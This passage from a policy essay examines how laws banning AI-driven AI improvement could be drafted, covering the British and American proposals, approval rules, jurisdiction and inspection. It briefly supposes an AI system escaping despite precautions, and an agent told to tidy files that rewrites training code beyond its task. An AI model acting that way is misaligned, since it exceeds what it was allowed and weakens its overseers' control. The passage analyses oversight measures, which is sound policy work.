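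(T − W) / (S − W)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model could reach 80%, and weak supervision brings it to 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

A higher score helps people who want to control more capable systems. It also helps a developer who wants to train a better product where correct answers are scarce or expensive, so an official couldn't use the score to tell the two purposes apart.

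The major-role test would forbid the project whatever its purpose. It is less clear whether the Beijing wording would, because people helped set up the project but did not design the experiments. Whether the MIRI agreement would forbid it depends on how much the resulting method improved training.

Under ControlAI's British draft, someone charged with intentionally developing or facilitating superintelligence cannot defend the work by showing that it was "intended to produce benefits of any kind" or that it followed a voluntary code of practice. This stops a company from excusing everything it does as safety research, but it also prevents a real safety team from using that defence. The American bill has a small exemption that, according to Teknofilo, would let developers modify covered systems during the pause to remove precursor capabilities or to disable the systems. Research on supervision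 does neither, so Anthropic's agents would be limited to models below the threshold.

### Repairing "no AI may improve AI"

A drafter can start with the shortest version of the ban and revise it each time a case shows that the wording fails. The clauses below are illustrations and don't come from any actual proposal.

> No AI may improve AI.

This binds nobody, because a court cannot punish a program. The duty has to fall on a person.

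> No person may use an AI system to improve an AI system, or knowingly leave one free to do so.

The new wording about leaving a system free prohibits an engineer from giving an agent access to its own weights and leaving it unattended. The phrase "an AI system" also covers a system that retrains itself. The rule no longer covers a system that escapes despite reasonable precautions, so the drafter needs separate rules on security.

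But the clause still forbids a hospital from using Claude to improve its X-ray classifier. The drafter can restrict the clause to improving frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above a level of computing power or measured ability that an agency revises each year. This exempts the hospital, but it also exempts a laboratory that has its AI agents develop a training method on small models and then uses the method on a large one, so the drafter has to include methods as well.

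> No person may use an AI system to improve a frontier model or a method intended for one, or knowingly leave a system free to do so.

A professor may now break the law by having an AI test an idea on a very small model if she hopes the idea will work on larger ones. That burdens universities, but leaving methods out of the rule would defeat its purpose.

Replacing "an AI system" with "a found AI system, or software that one has written" exempts the hand-written search program, but identical code would be illegal if Copilot wrote it. A drafter who finds that absurd could exempt software that a person has read and approved.

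"Improve" is also a poor verb for a criminal law, because people can't know whether a change is an improvement until they test it. A rule that covers deciding what to change would be more workable.

> No person may use a found AI system, or software that one has written, to decide what to change in a frontier model or a method intended for one.

For this clause, the law would define "change" to include training methods, data and grading, training code, chips, and the tools that run with the model. Failed experiments now count, as do AI-made data and improvements to the tools around a model whose weights stay the same. An AI may correct a typo because it isn't deciding what the code should do. It may also write most of the code, as long as engineers have decided what to build. This exemption is large, so the clause would not much help a laboratory that wanted to slow down its use of AI.

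This wording is also easy to exploit. An engineer could tell an agent to "make training faster" and claim to have made the decision herself. To prevent this, the drafter can require a named person to understand what each change or experiment does and approve it before it takes effect. The clause can also exclude "nominal or perfunctory" involvement, a phrase the British draft uses about precursor skills. This would make bulk approval illegal, but a laboratory with enough qualified reviewers could still automate a great deal.

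Requiring approval for every change would make AlphaEvolve nearly unusable for training code, because it tries thousands of versions of a program. It would also rule out the method in *Constitutional AI*, because nobody could approve each answer. One approval could instead cover a fixed procedure, if a person has set the goal and the scoring rule and the AI cannot alter them. For faster code, the law could also limit the total saving in training time to, say, 5% a year. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would fit within that limit, but five more savings of 1% would bring the total to about 5.9% (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059) and exceed it. The law could not set a similar limit for AI-made data, because it is much harder to measure how much one dataset contributed.

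An AI may also improve a model when nobody asked it to. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to tidy up old files, and it also rewrites the data-loading code, which speeds up training. She has not broken the rule, because the speedup was an accident, but the laboratory would like to keep it. The clause should require her to report the change and stop using it until somebody has reviewed it. ControlAI's draft is a useful model. It requires a self-reporting scheme for accidental results, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from reporting them, but only people who had taken prescribed precautions could benefit.

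Safety research still needs an exemption. The law can name specific exempt activities, such as testing finished models, but that would not be enough to cover Anthropic's automated researchers. An agency could license their experiments on smaller models and review any new training method before a developer used it on a frontier model. The review would protect against capability work disguised as safety research, but it could also delay a method that people urgently needed to control an existing system.

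With these repairs, the clause reads:

> A person must not use a found AI system, or software that such a system has written, to decide what to change in a frontier model or a method intended for one, or knowingly leave either free to decide this. This covers changes to training methods, data and grading, code, chips, and tools that run with the model. The work is lawful if a named person who understands the change approves it before it takes effect. Nominal or perfunctory approval does not count. One approval may cover a fixed procedure for making data or finding faster code if a person has set its goal and scoring rule and the total saving in training time stays within the yearly limit. Anyone who discovers an unapproved change must report it and stop using it until a person approves it. Testing a finished model, studying its inner workings and filtering dangerous material from data are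 exempt. The agency may license other safety research on smaller models, and must review new methods before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

The repaired clause forbids using agents whose work is approved in bulk, and it requires approval for the model's changes to its own tools and for new chip designs. It allows the other cases within the limits above. People can find a better training method by themselves, and preventing that would require banning the research. An engineer may ask a model for advice and follow it, as long as she understands it. Removing that exemption would require policing conversations with models.

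Someone would still have to define "frontier model", "understands" and "fixed procedure". "Understands" is the hardest to define, because engineers often adopt a training method that works before anyone can explain why it does. A court could require less than a full explanation, for example that the reviewer could describe the change, predict its likely effects and say which tests would reveal a problem.

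### Whom the rule reaches

Even a national ban that defined the forbidden research perfectly would not bind developers in other countries. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are rough and predate the current Chinese and American models, but they explain why Scher and colleagues want a worldwide agreement.

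National laws can reach some work with foreign connections. ControlAI's draft treats a person who directs or materially influences work in Britain as working there, and a court may look at who provided the money, staff and computing power. An executive in California could therefore be liable for a project in London. The American ban covers acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), so a company could not buy a system built abroad. It is less clear whether a company would be acquiring superintelligence if it sent its research questions to an automated laboratory overseas and received only the answers.

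Countries can also pressure those that refuse to join. IDAIS proposed making access to global markets depend on an audit of whether a country's rules meet an international standard. This could work on a company that sells AI services worldwide, but it would have little effect on a military laboratory with no customers.

Government projects within Britain are also a problem. The parts of ControlAI's draft that create the main offences expressly bind the Crown, which includes government departments. The part containing the penalties and inspection powers does not, and British laws normally bind the Crown only by express words or clear implication. A minister might therefore have to obey the ban while inspectors lacked the power to enter the ministry's laboratory. The Home Secretary would also decide whether to authorise an inspection of a fellow minister's project. One added line could extend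 the penalties and inspection powers to the Crown, but independent inspection would require an inspector who does not answer to the government.

The American summary forbids any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government, so whether the ban covers federal agencies would depend largely on how courts read "entity". Naming federal agencies and their contractors would be safer. Even then, inspectors would need security clearances to examine a classified project, and the administration running the project controls who gets them.

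The law can more easily cover a system that a company never sells, but officials have more trouble finding it. Under the American bill, companies would have to submit their plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. The first requirement matters more here because it applies even if the company never deploys anything. But a model trained with less computing power than the threshold might never appear in a plan. IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds, which would leave the same gap. The repaired clause avoids this gap because it applies to any use, including use inside the company, and covers helpers of any size.

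Officials would still need a way to find out whether a company is using AI to improve AI. The House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track self-improving AI, according to Whitesides's House office. That would show which systems can do this work, but not necessarily which companies are using them for it. ControlAI's draft goes further and would let inspectors enter business premises, demand records and test a company's AI systems without its staff watching. If the company isn't already under monitoring duties, inspectors would first need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence.

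Those grounds would often have to come from employees. Teknofilo reports that under the American bill, people without decision-making roles would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry rather than prison, with possible exemptions for whistle-blowers. These penalties could give an engineer who suspected that her team's agents were breaking the law a strong reason to report it before somebody else did. But a laboratory where agents do most of the research may have only a few engineers, and they may not know what the agents have changed.
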